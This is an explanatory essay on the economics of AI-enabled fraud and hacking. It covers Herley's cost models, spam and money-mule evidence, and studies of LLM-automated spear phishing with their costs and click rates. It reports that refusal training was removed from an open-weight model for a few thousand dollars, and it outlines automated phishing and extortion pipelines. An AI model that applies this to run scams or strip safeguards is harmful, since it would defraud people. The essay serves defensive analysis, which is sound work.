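# Fixed and marginal costs of AI misuse, and what they mean for defense

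## How did the cost of labor limit online crime before AI?

Economists distinguish between fixed costs, which a producer pays once regardless of output, and marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit. A newspaper pays its reporters the same whether it prints a thousand copies or a million, but it pays for paper and delivery with every copy. For an online criminal, the unit is a target. The fixed cost covers software, servers and writing a script, and the marginal cost is the cost of attacking one more person or organization.

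The split between fixed and marginal costs matters for AI misuse, meaning the use of AI to defraud people, manipulate them or break into their computers. A swindler who researches and writes each letter by hand needs more hours or more accomplices for every new victim. If an AI system can write the letters, the swindler pays once to set it up and then little for each further victim, so some crimes that used to take too much work may become worth committing. Defenders can use AI too, so it also matters how much it costs to protect each additional user once a defense has been built.

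Before AI, the cost of labor limited much online crime. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2010) asked why most internet users never experience most attacks, even though few have good security. He answered that attacks cost money, and that an attack that takes somebody's time costs more than it would earn from most people.

### The cost of one more target

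Let N be the number of targets, F the fixed cost and c the marginal cost. The total cost of a campaign is then

C(N) = F + cN

and the average cost per target is F/N + c. Two invented campaigns show how differently this can behave. In the first, a spammer spends $10,000 on software and servers and $0.0001 on each message. Ten million messages cost $11,000, or about $0.0011 each. In the second, a fraudster researches each recipient and writes a personal letter, which takes $50 worth of work, with next to no fixed cost. A thousand letters cost $50,000. For fewer than 200 recipients the letters are the cheaper method, because the spammer has to find the $10,000 before sending anything. At ten million recipients the letters would cost $500 million.

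Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* defines an attack as scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, so that C(2N), the cost of attacking 2N targets, is far below 2C(N). An attack is non-scalable if its cost is proportional to N. The spammer who goes from ten million messages to twenty million pays $12,000 instead of $11,000, while the letter writer who goes from 1,000 to 2,000 pays exactly twice as much. Herley's examples of scalable attacks include viruses, worms and phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages in bulk to obtain passwords or money. Attacks that need effort for each target are non-scalable, such as spear phishing, where the attacker tailors the message to one recipient, or guessing a password from the name of somebody's dog. Users see scalable attacks every day, but Herley reckons they are a minority of the attacks that are technically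 possible.

Under this definition, an attack looks scalable only while the fixed cost is a large share of the total, because with a cost function of this form the gap between 2C(N) and C(2N) is always F. If the spammer sends a billion messages, sending them costs $100,000, and a second billion raises the total from $110,000 to $210,000. Cost now grows almost in proportion to N, though each message still costs only about a hundredth of a cent. So the size of c matters as well as how the total grows. Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026), in *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, also find that two categories are too few. They study attacks on voting systems and other cryptographic protocols, and one pattern they describe is a threshold, where the attacker gets nothing from the first four successful breaks and everything from the fifth.

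### What the attacker has to pay for

A criminal who wants money has to make a profit on average. Herley writes this condition as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain per attack and C is the cost per attack. The average includes failed attempts, which are usually the great majority. The spammer who sends ten million messages needs to earn more than $0.0011 per message. At $100 per victim, that takes more than 110 victims, or about one recipient in 91,000. The letter writer needs to earn more than $50 per letter, so more than half of the recipients would have to pay at $100 per victim, or more than one in a hundred at $5,000 per victim.

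C must also cover the whole attack, which Herley divides into three tasks. The attacker must choose a victim, gain access to something (an account, a computer or the victim's trust), and cash out by turning that access into money they can keep.

Mass attackers don't have to choose targets because they attack everybody, but a campaign that reaches millions alerts defenders and attracts rivals who copy it. An attacker who spends real effort on each target has to choose, which is difficult because nobody can see from outside who will fall for a trick and has money to lose. Choosing is even harder when the density of viable targets, the share of people who would be profitable to attack, is low.

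Access was the most automated part of cybercrime before AI, but Herley gave several reasons to think that attacks still cost their perpetrators something. If any attack were free, criminals would run it against everyone all the time, and spam would overwhelm all other traffic. There is also no obvious reason to expect a script that finds dozens of victims today to find dozens more each day after. And many schemes that begin with a script need human labor later. In the Nigerian advance-fee scam, the opening email goes out in bulk, but a person must then patiently manipulate whoever answers.

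Handling replies adds to the marginal cost. Suppose one recipient in 100,000 answers the invented spam campaign and each answer takes $50 of somebody's time. Ten million messages bring 100 answers, which cost $5,000 to handle, five times as much as the sending. If c is the cost of sending one message, r the share of recipients who answer and h the cost of handling one answer, the marginal cost per target is c + rh. Once c is much smaller than rh, cheaper sending makes little difference to the marginal cost.

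Herley's condition applies only to attackers who want to make money. A vandal who wants to deface a website, or a government that wants a dissident's email, succeeds by gaining access and may not care what the attack cost.

### Why stolen bank passwords were cheap

Cashing out was the hardest of the three tasks to automate, and bank fraud is the clearest example. Passwords were easy to steal in large numbers. In 2011 Softpedia, reporting on research by Herley and his Microsoft colleague Dinei Florêncio, said the black-market price of a login to a $5,000 account was about $5.

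*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from Regulation E, a US Federal Reserve rule under which consumers get their money back when somebody steals their bank password. If a transfer needs only a password, the customer can later deny authorizing it, and the bank then reverses it. So a thief who sends the money straight to his own account will probably lose it again.

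Thieves moved stolen money through money mules, people who pass it through their own bank accounts, often without knowing that it is stolen. Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* describes mules who answer work-at-home advertisements and keep 10 percent of what they handle. Suppose $5,000 arrives from a victim's account. The mule keeps $500 and wires $4,500 to the thief through a service such as Western Union, which does not reverse payments. When the victim complains, the bank reverses the original $5,000 transfer, leaving the mule $4,500 out of pocket. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) therefore concludes that the attacker ends up stealing the mule's money, not the victim's or the bank's.

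A mule could handle only one or two transfers before payments began to bounce, so thieves had to keep recruiting new ones, and this work grew with the number of thefts. A gang with a million passwords and enough mules for 2,000 transfers could empty at most 2,000 accounts. The other 998,000 passwords were worth almost nothing to it, and using better phishing software to steal another million would not have made it richer.

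The price evidence for this argument is weaker than the reasoning. Herley himself calls the reports of asking prices anecdotal, and a low price might also mean that many of the passwords on sale did not work. The argument also depends on banks being able to reverse most transfers and on laws that make them refund customers, so it loses its force where victims can make irreversible payments.

### What spam earned

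Spam was the most purely scalable attack of the period, and researchers measured what it earned. Their figures, from about 2008 to 2012, are not a reliable guide to criminal incomes today, but they show how little money a nearly free attack could bring in.

In 2008 an IBM representative said that a single botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control, was earning close to $2 million a day from spam. Researchers who studied the same botnet from the inside estimated that it earned at most $9,500 a day, or about $3.5 million a year.

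Several of those researchers then tried to measure the whole trade. In *Show Me the Money*, Kanich, Weaver and colleagues noticed that online shops selling counterfeit drugs and software numbered their orders consecutively. Anyone who bought something twice could subtract the first order number from the second to learn how many orders had come in between. The team placed 156 orders with ten sales networks. Seven pharmacy networks were taking more than 82,000 orders a month between them, and three software networks more than 37,000. The two largest pharmacies each had revenue of about $1 million a month or more. The team estimated that spam-advertised pharmacies as a whole took in many tens of millions of dollars a year, far less than the world was spending on anti-spam technology.

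The method counts orders that the card company later declined, so the order totals are upper bounds, but the price estimates assume that every customer bought one item in the smallest quantity. Kanich and colleagues could check their result in one case, using a pharmacy network's leaked payment records. These showed $609,000 over 27 days, or $58 an order, compared with their estimate of $57. The spammers received only a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of each sale they brought in.

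Estimates of what botnet owners earned are lower still. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, reported that the botnet behind a third of all spam in 2010 made its owners around $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. Even if the other two thirds of spam paid equally well, the total would be about $8 million. MIT Technology Review's *No One Knows How Much Cybercrime Really Costs* (2016) similarly reports that Grum, a botnet that the authorities took down in 2012, made nearly $3 million a year from 18 billion messages a day, or less than 50 cents per million messages.

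These results partly support Herley's argument and partly correct it. Kanich and colleagues pointed out that Herley and Florêncio had no data on any criminal's sales when they argued that many cybercrimes barely paid. The results showed a real business with regular customers, but it was small, and sending more spam did not make it large.

### Many people crudely, or a few people well

In a 2010 paper, Herley compared a mass attacker and a targeted attacker with the same budget. An attacker's revenue is N × Y × V, where N is the number of targets, Y is the yield (the share of targets who become victims), and V is the average revenue per victim. For the mass attacker, he used a documented campaign of 350 million emails that brought in about $2,800, with roughly one sale per 12.5 million messages. If the campaign just broke even, it also cost about $2,800, or $0.000008 per message. That is less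 than a tenth of the marginal cost per message in the invented spam campaign above. At this response rate, the invented campaign would have made less than one sale.

If the targeted attacker spends the same $2,800 on labor, with one hour at the US minimum wage for each target, they can reach 386 people. The mass attacker reaches about 900,000 times as many.

To catch up, the targeted attacker needs a higher yield, richer victims or both. Whether a higher yield alone is enough depends on how well mass attacks work. To match ordinary spam at $100 a victim, the targeted attacker would need to fool 28 of the 386 targets, or 7 percent. That looks possible, since Herley cites an experiment in which 72 percent of people fell for phishing emails tailored to them. But 16 percent fell for generic emails in the same experiment, about two million times the success rate of ordinary spam. If a mass attacker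 gets anything like 16 percent, even fooling every target would multiply the targeted attacker's yield by only about six, while the mass attacker reaches 900,000 times as many people.

Herley's stronger reason for thinking that targeted attackers cannot compete on yield is that mass attackers drive down prices. They flood the market with whatever they steal, as they did with bank passwords, and its value falls. Mass attackers can make up for this by attacking more people at little extra cost, but a targeted attacker still spends an hour of work on each person and earns less for it every year.

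Targeted attackers needed richer victims. Their attacks are profitable if a few people hold most of the money and outsiders can tell who those people are. Wealth and fame are both distributed in roughly this way, so some people were always worth the effort. For everyone else, an hour of a criminal's time cost more than it was likely to bring in. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) quotes Herley as telling a workshop that "non-scalable attacks have to be selective attacks."

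Mass attackers also could not afford to personalize messages the way targeted attackers did. In Herley's example, personal messages work four and a half times as well as generic ones, but personalizing them is profitable only if it adds less than $0.00002 to the cost of each message. At the minimum wage, that pays for about a hundredth of a second of work. Any personalization therefore had to be done by software, which in 2010 could do little more than insert a name.

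Attackers could therefore target many people crudely or a few people well, and people of ordinary means mostly faced crude attacks. Herley's distinction treated personalized mass attacks as unprofitable, but Hetzel and colleagues think this "might no longer hold true in times of artificial intelligence."

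## Which of an attacker's costs does AI cut, and which does it leave?

AI can cut an attacker's fixed costs, for instance by writing the software for a scam. It can cut the marginal cost by researching and replying to each victim. It can also raise the success rate, so that more targets pay.

Suppose a fraudster pays $10,000 for software and a script, then spends $50 of labor on each of 1,000 people, and one in 50 pays $1,000. The campaign takes in $20,000 and costs $60,000. If an AI model produces the software and script for $1,000, the loss shrinks from $40,000 to $31,000. If the model instead does the research and correspondence for 50 cents a person, the campaign makes a profit of $9,500. If better messages double the success rate and nothing else changes, the fraudster still loses $20,000. With 100,000 targets, the saving on the fixed cost is still $9,000, while the saving on the marginal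 cost is almost $5 million.

AI probably cuts some of an attacker's costs and leaves others. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated AI's effect on the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. They estimated that AI raised the total risk in seven of the nine, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The estimates are judgments, supplied by nine security experts for one kind of attack and by language models playing the part of experts for the other eight. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

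The success rate is the hardest of the three to estimate. WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) describes a small simulation with 22 unwitting volunteers, in which chatbots did better than human scammers by some measures at the long conversations that come before a request for money. Attackers can also tolerate mistakes that would rule out a model for other work. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model invents something, the attacker loses about a tenth of the revenue.

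### The price of running the model

An AI attack isn't free to run, but it can be cheap to build, partly because the model's developer has already paid most of the cost by training the model. A criminal who rents the model pays a small share of the training cost through the price, and one who downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers, pays none of it.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but removing that training is also a one-time job. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, reports that an Anthropic team with no experience at this removed it from the open-weight model GLM-5.3 using about $4,400 of computing. Anthropic thought an experienced team might need $1,200. Within days of the model's release, several developers had published versions without the refusal training, so a criminal who waited a week could avoid that cost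 as well.

AI lowers the marginal cost of an attack only as far as the inference cost, which is the price of the computing used to run the model. A spam program performs the same few trivial operations for every recipient. An agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, uses more computing because it has to read about each target, decide what to do, write something and react to the result.

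The cost of running a model can be very low. In *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), researchers built a prototype that used a language model to run an extortion attack from start to finish. Each run used 23,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which developers bill, and cost about 70 cents. The researchers thought smaller open-weight models could bring this down to zero, but a criminal running one would still pay for hardware and electricity. The security researcher Fred Heiding says that in his work on phishing emails, AI models were more cost-efficient than even scammers in lower-income countries.

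Harder targets take more computing. In hacking tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. On two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill.

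An attacker can choose the marginal cost of a successful break-in by deciding how much computing to spend on each target. Suppose that spending $1 per target breaks into 20 percent of them, and that each doubling of the budget adds 10 percentage points. Each success then costs $5 at $1 per target, $6.67 at $2, and $10 at $4. A criminal with thousands of interchangeable targets does best by spending $1 on each and moving on. An attacker who wants to get into one particular company will keep spending.

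In July 2026 AISI published prices for 100-million-token attempts at an attack on a simulated company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the network had no defenders. According to Crosley, an attempt cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. None of these attempts completed the attack, although other models had done so by then. Crosley roughly estimates that a run of one model that did complete it costs a few hundred dollars.

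According to SecurityWeek, the price of commercial language models fell roughly 80 percent between early 2025 and early 2026. At that rate, a 70-cent attack would cost 14 cents a year later if it used the same number of tokens.

### When it pays to attack everyone

How much difference does a lower marginal cost make? *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) contains a simple way to work it out. Take a population of N people, of whom M are viable targets, so that the density is d = M/N. Attacking a viable target brings a net profit of G, and attacking anybody else loses the cost of the attack, C. An attacker who goes after everyone finds dN viable targets and wastes effort on the other (1 − d)N people, so the total return is

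N × (dG − (1 − d)C)

This is positive when dG is greater than (1 − d)C. Collecting the terms in d gives the condition

d > C/(G + C)

Suppose a successful attack brings in $1,000. If each attack costs $50, the density of viable targets must exceed 50/1,050, or about one person in 21. At 50 cents per attack, it must exceed 0.50/1,000.50, or about one in 2,000.

Suppose 200 people in a town of 100,000 are viable, or one in 500, and a criminal who attacks everyone earns $200,000 from those 200. At $50 an attack, the criminal spends $5 million, nearly all of it wasted on people who aren't viable. If the cost falls to 50 cents, attacking the whole town costs $50,000 and makes a profit of $150,000, even though the people are no more gullible than before.

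In a second version of the model, the attacker scores people by how promising they look, using clues such as their address or employer, and attacks only those above a cutoff. In one of Herley's examples, a viable target outscores a non-viable one 90 percent of the time, one person in 100 is viable, and a success earns nine times what a failure costs. At the most profitable cutoff, the attacker reaches 34 percent of the viable targets and 1.3 percent of everybody else.

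If attacks cost an eleventh as much and the scores are no better, the criminal's best cutoff includes 82 percent of the viable targets and 18 percent of everybody else. In a population of a million, the number of victims rises from 3,400 to about 8,200, and the number of people the criminal attacks without success rises from about 13,000 to 180,000.

Cheap attempts also make criminals less vulnerable to bad luck. Herley considers an attacker who spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. With a budget of $10,000, the attacker has about a 60 percent chance of running out of money before finding a victim, even if the attack would be profitable in the long run. At 50 cents an attempt, the same budget buys 20,000 attempts, and the chance of finding no victims is practically zero. Small-time criminals can then try schemes that only well-funded gangs could afford before.

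For the condition to hold, C has to cover the whole attack, as in Herley's earlier profit condition. Herley also assumes only one attacker and a negligible risk of arrest.

### Why scammers said they were from Nigeria

Herley used this model to explain why so many advance-fee scammers mention Nigeria. On a website that collects their emails, 51 percent of the emails mentioned Nigeria and a further 34 percent mentioned another West African country. Many people have heard of the Nigerian scam, so Nigeria looks like the worst place to claim to be from, and scammers who lie about everything else could easily name a different country.

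His answer is that an absurd email saves the scammer work on the replies. People who reply but get suspicious and drop out before paying waste the scammer's time. An email about stolen millions in West Africa puts off nearly everyone except the few who might send money, so the scammer's time goes to them. A more plausible email would bring in more replies and more victims, but less profit.

The table compares two invented emails sent to the same ten million people. Every victim pays $1,000. The table leaves out the sending cost because it is the same for both emails.

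| | Replies | Victims | Profit if each reply costs $50 to handle | Profit if each reply costs $0.50 to handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd email | 100 | 20 | $15,000 | $19,950 |
| Plausible email | 10,000 | 100 | −$400,000 | $95,000 |

The plausible email loses money when people handle the replies, because only one reply in 100 leads to a payment and the scammer needs about one in 20 to break even. If a model handles the replies for 50 cents each, the plausible email earns almost five times as much as the absurd one.

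Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Schneier and Raghavan argued in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023) that one scammer with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, in any language, and could deceive people who would never have believed the old scam story about the king of Nigeria.

Herley inferred his explanation from the scammers' costs. He had no access to their accounts and did not test other wordings. If he is right, the emails were ridiculous because labor was expensive, and people who rely on spotting such emails will lose that warning as replies get cheaper. The 50-cent figure assumes that the model can take a victim all the way to payment. If a person has to handle the last stage, the cost of that stage remains.

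### How many users a flaw must reach

Fixed costs matter most in attacks on software. An attacker has to find a vulnerability, a flaw that weakens a program's security, and then develop an exploit, a working method of using it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the value of such an attack with a simple equation:

value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit

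Here "profit per exploit" means what the attacker makes from each affected user. The cost of development hardly depends on the number of users, because someone has to take the program apart and understand it regardless. Popular programs are usually harder to attack because more people have tested them, but not in proportion to their popularity. Carlini and colleagues write that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper.

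An attacker breaks even when the number of affected users equals the development cost divided by the profit per user. If each user is worth $1 and development costs $100,000, the attacker needs 100,000 users. If AI cuts the development cost to $1,000, the attacker needs 1,000. Attacking a program with 10,000 users would have lost $90,000 at the old cost, so having few users protected the program. At the new cost, the same attack makes a profit of $9,000.

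This break-even point assumes that the exploit works on every user. If it works on only one in five, the program needs 5,000 users. Inference also raises the break-even point. If the attacker spends 70 cents on inference for each person whose computer is compromised, the $1 profit shrinks to 30 cents, and the attacker needs about 3,300 affected users instead of 1,000. This spending pays off only if it brings in more than it costs, for example by finding something on the computer that this particular victim would pay to keep private. Carlini and colleagues found in 2025 that some of the attacks they tried were still too expensive to use widely, but they expected falling prices to change that.

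### What stays expensive

When one part of an attack gets cheaper, the other parts make up a larger share of the total cost. Suppose a fraudster has to approach ten people at $50 each to find one who pays, and then spends $300 getting the money out. Each success costs $800. If a model approaches people for 50 cents each, a success costs $305. Making the model free would save only another $5.

Cash-out is likely to be the largest remaining cost in many frauds. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, He and Loh (2026), who work on fraud at the ride-hailing company Grab, divide a fraud ring's costs into scripts and equipment, fake customer accounts, and the merchant accounts, bank cards and money mules used to move the money out. Scripts and fake accounts get cheaper per unit as the ring grows. Merchant accounts and bank cards, like the mules that password thieves depended on, do not get cheaper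 in bulk, because each account or card has to pass its own identity check. They may even get more expensive as demand rises. He and Loh conclude that a ring cannot be large, cheap and spread across many cash-out points at once.

If they are right, rings that want to operate at large scale and low cost will send their money through a few points, where a platform can look for it. He and Loh checked this against two past frauds. In one, a warning sign was right only 16 percent of the time by itself, but more than 91 percent of the time when they looked for merchants where it was concentrated. This fits the argument, but two known frauds cannot show how many rings spread their money widely enough to escape notice.

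Cashing out is easier where nobody checks identities. He and Loh expect their argument to be weaker where criminals can use lax cryptocurrency exchanges or resell digital goods automatically. McKenzie, in *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, a podcast on AI and fraud, adds gift cards. Criminals can move $50,000 by buying a hundred $500 cards, and he says the companies selling them are very bad at noticing. So how much the difficulty of cashing out protects people depends largely on which payment methods criminals can use.

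Attackers also have to reach their targets. If one employee reports a deceptive email, the administrator can block similar messages to everyone else, so writing more of them may achieve little. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that an attacker can get around this by spreading messages over more organizations, as long as those organizations don't share what they find. On platforms, fraudsters still need accounts, which they buy or register by script and lose when the platform detects the fraud.

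The risk of arrest is also a cost. Suppose each attack carries a one-in-100,000 chance of a punishment that the criminal would pay $1 million to avoid. That risk adds $10 to the cost of each attack, 20 times the 50-cent inference cost. Under Herley's condition, with G at $1,000, it raises the required density from one person in 2,000 to about one in 96. But the chance of arrest varies widely. McKenzie notes that police are organized around crimes in which everyone involved is within their reach, and that many professional scam operations have the backing or tolerance of a state. For those groups, the cost of this risk may be close to zero.

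The human experts Murray and colleagues consulted also discussed costs that have little to do with technology. They considered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Some argued that the hardest part of entering the business is being accepted as an affiliate, a partner who carries out attacks with an established gang's software. One gang, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could do without a gang by reusing old ransomware code, though one objection was that a gang needs a known name for its threats to be credible.

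Finally, victims have only so much money. The experts said that gangs already set ransoms according to the size of the company, and that a larger demand may put the company out of business. Some thought AI might still push payments up by finding more frightening threats. The supply of easy victims also runs out. A panelist quoted by Golden Gate Institute described ransomware groups seizing on a cheap new exploit, scanning the internet for organizations with the flaw, and having "used up" the victims within a couple of weeks.

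### More attackers, the same victims

Attackers have to share this limited supply. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing to fishing in waters that nobody owns. Money that one phisher steals is no longer there for the next, and victims become more careful. Because nobody can keep newcomers out, people keep taking up phishing until the average phisher earns no more than other work would pay.

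Suppose a phishing campaign would earn $100 if it were the only one, and that for every thousand campaigns under way in a year, each earns a dollar less. If a campaign costs $40, counting the phisher's time, people keep launching them until there are 60,000, each earning $40. The total stolen is $2.4 million. If AI then cuts the cost to $10, the first phishers to use it still earn $40 per campaign, but others copy them until there are 90,000 campaigns, each earning $10. The total stolen falls to $900,000.

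In this model, cheaper phishing leads to 50% more campaigns but less stolen money. Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* quotes Herley's summary of the phisher's position: "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs." Most recipients lose time and trust instead of money, and Herley and Florêncio thought that this loss of trust in email and online commerce mattered more than the stolen dollars.

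One paper estimated that phishing cost Americans about $61 million a year, and warned that the figure might be off by a factor of two or more. A separate study had counted 113,000 participants in one underground market. An equal share for each of them would have been about $540 a year. Phishers may stay in the business despite such low pay because stories of easy money keep attracting newcomers, and the more experienced can make a living by selling them tools.

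The same model gives the opposite result for crimes that start out expensive. If a campaign costs $80, only 20,000 are worth running and the total stolen is $1.6 million. Cutting the cost to $40 raises the number of campaigns to 60,000 and the total to $2.4 million, because there were still plenty of victims nobody had reached. Herley and Florêncio believed that bulk phishing had long passed this stage, since by one estimate two thirds of the population had already received phishing emails. Fraud that used to take weeks of work per victim probably had not, so making it cheaper is more likely to increase the amount stolen.

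There are some signs that cybercrime is getting easier to enter. Anthropic reports that a growing number of actors use AI for cyber operations, and that the share it rates as medium or high risk rose from 33 to 56 percent in under a year. It also found that actors no longer need to be among the most technically sophisticated to operate across every stage of an attack. Some of these actors may be established criminals who have started using AI, so the figures do not show how many are new to crime.

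AI could also enlarge the pool of victims, which the 2008 model does not allow for. An AI that writes well and keeps replying may fool people who never fell for the old emails. If that tripled the pool in the $10 example, so that each campaign's earnings fell by a dollar for every 3,000 campaigns instead of every 1,000, phishers would run 270,000 campaigns. They would steal $2.7 million, more than the $2.4 million they took when a campaign cost $40, but each campaign would still earn only $10.

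## What does AI do to the cost of spam and phishing?

A spear phishing campaign has four steps. The attacker finds facts about the target, writes a message that uses them, gets it past the spam filter, and follows up with anyone who responds. Before language models, software could do little more than send the messages. Somebody had to find useful facts about the target, and somebody fluent in the target's language had to write the message. Often somebody also had to talk the victim into paying, or use a stolen password before the victim changed it.

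Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, timed themselves researching four targets and writing each a phishing email by hand. Each target took about 23 minutes to research and another 10 to write to, which costs about $19 at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour.

*Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) showed that models could do some of the work of phishing for almost nothing. Hazell used a script to copy the Wikipedia page of every British Member of Parliament elected in 2019, had GPT-3.5 turn each page into a short biography, and then generated personalized emails to more than 600 of them. Each email cost a fraction of a cent. He estimated that generating 1,000 spear phishing emails with Anthropic's Claude would cost $10 and take less than two hours. He sent none of the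 emails, so he could not say whether anyone would have fallen for them. Politicians with Wikipedia pages are also unusually easy to research.

### The 2024 experiment

In an earlier experiment with 112 participants, people wrote more effective phishing emails than GPT-4 did (Heiding et al., *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, 2024). Between 30 and 44 percent of recipients clicked on the GPT-4 emails, compared with 69 to 79 percent for emails that people wrote by following a set of persuasion rules.

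For the later study, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25:

- The control group received ordinary spam from the researchers' own inboxes, reworded until email programs stopped blocking it. 12 percent clicked on the link.
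- The second group received an email by human experts, who offered research positions to students from any field. 54 percent clicked.
- For the third group, an agent built on GPT-4o searched the web for each participant and wrote a profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write a personal email. 54 percent clicked.
- The fourth group received emails produced in the same way, but a person could correct them before they went out. 56 percent clicked.

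The agent found accurate and useful information about 88 percent of the people it researched and confused 4 percent with somebody else. Checking and correcting an email took a person 2 minutes 41 seconds on average, and most corrections to the text changed only a few words. Without human help, each email cost about four cents.

With 25 people in each group, the true click rates for AI and human experts could easily differ by 20 percentage points in either direction. The tasks also differed, since the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the model wrote a new one for each person. The experts' email suited a group of students and researchers but would probably do worse with a more varied audience.

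### What a click is worth

Heiding and colleagues then estimated how much an attacker would earn. The expected revenue from one email is

m × p × q

where m is the money from a successful attack, p is the chance that the recipient clicks, and q is the chance that a click leads to a payment. They took $136 for m from an industry estimate. They found no credible figure for q, so they borrowed the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers: 0.6 percent in the worst industry, 2.35 percent in the median one and 7.9 percent in the best.

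In the middle case, a fully automated email brings in $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or $1.72. The model and the sending cost five cents. Heiding and colleagues allowed one minute of human time per email, so an attacker sends 60 an hour and makes about $100. Subtracting the $34.55 the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job leaves $66. An expert's email brings in almost the same amount but takes half an hour, so the expert makes $3.44 an hour, less than the ordinary job pays.

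The table shows the profit per hour at the US wage for the three values of q.

| Email | Human time per email | q = 0.6% | q = 2.35% | q = 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 15 min | −$34 | −$33 | −$30 |
| Human experts | 30 min | −$34 | −$31 | −$23 |
| Full automation | 1 min | −$11 | $66 | $310 |
| Automation with human edits | 4 min 24 s | −$25 | $7 | $109 |

At the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, full automation makes a profit in all three cases.

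The attacker also has to build the system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. At the Russian wage, a campaign recovers that cost once it reaches 2,859 people in the best case, 10,213 in the middle case and 54,123 in the worst. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), uses a global average wage instead, which gives 2,832, 9,878 and 45,860.

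The model leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so Heiding and colleagues say that it probably overestimates the profits. In the middle case at the US wage, an automated email makes a profit of about $1.09, or $2.03 for each recipient who clicks. If every click needs three and a half minutes of work, that profit is gone. If only the one click in 43 that leads to a payment needs work, the attacker breaks even at two and a half hours of work on each. The experiments stopped at the click, so they don't show which case is closer to the truth.

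### What larger experiments found

For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 staff at TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular security training. BIFOLD, the research institute where some of the researchers work, calls it the largest field study of its kind in its announcement, *AI Goes Phishing*.

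Their system needed only an email address. It searched the web for it, read the first five results, wrote a profile, chose a fictitious sender who might plausibly write to this person, and composed the email. Small open-weight models did all of this on a single graphics processor in about 45 seconds per email. Producing 4,010 emails cost about $120, or three cents each.

Personalized AI emails had a click rate of 10 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for generic emails written by AI and 4.1 percent for generic emails written by a person. A security researcher also wrote to 100 people by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each, and 24.2 percent of them clicked.

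Handwritten emails still worked better, but each click cost much more. A click on an AI email cost about 30 cents. Seven minutes of work cost about $4 at the US wage, so a click on a handwritten email cost about $17, or $2.60 at the Russian wage. Writing by hand is therefore worth the extra money only for an attacker who needs to fool one particular person rather than anyone who will click.

The comparison with generic emails probably overstates the effect of personalization. The personalized emails went only to staff the web search had found something about, while most of the generic emails went to staff it had found nothing about. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information, and on average about 6 percent clicked. Personalization nearly doubled the click rate compared with that group.

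Both AI and human emails did far worse in Braunschweig than in the 2024 experiment. The staff there had not signed up for emails from researchers, and the university had warned them about phishing emails a week before the first one arrived. The models were also weaker than commercial ones, and Czybik and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound. But they had arranged for the university's spam filter to let their emails through, which a criminal cannot do.

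More information about a target did not make the emails more effective. Among the third of staff with the most public information, 6.3 percent clicked, compared with more than 12 percent of the others. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and lost the details that would have made the emails convincing.

To test the effect of personal details, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working Americans to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had tailored to them. When the model had only their workplace, people said they would open the link in 31.9 percent of cases. When it also had their name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project, the figure rose to 43.0 percent. Wrong details could make an email less convincing. One participant grew suspicious of a request to bring lesson plans because they don't write any. The participants knew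 the emails were fake, so the figures measure how convincing people found them, not how many would click at work.

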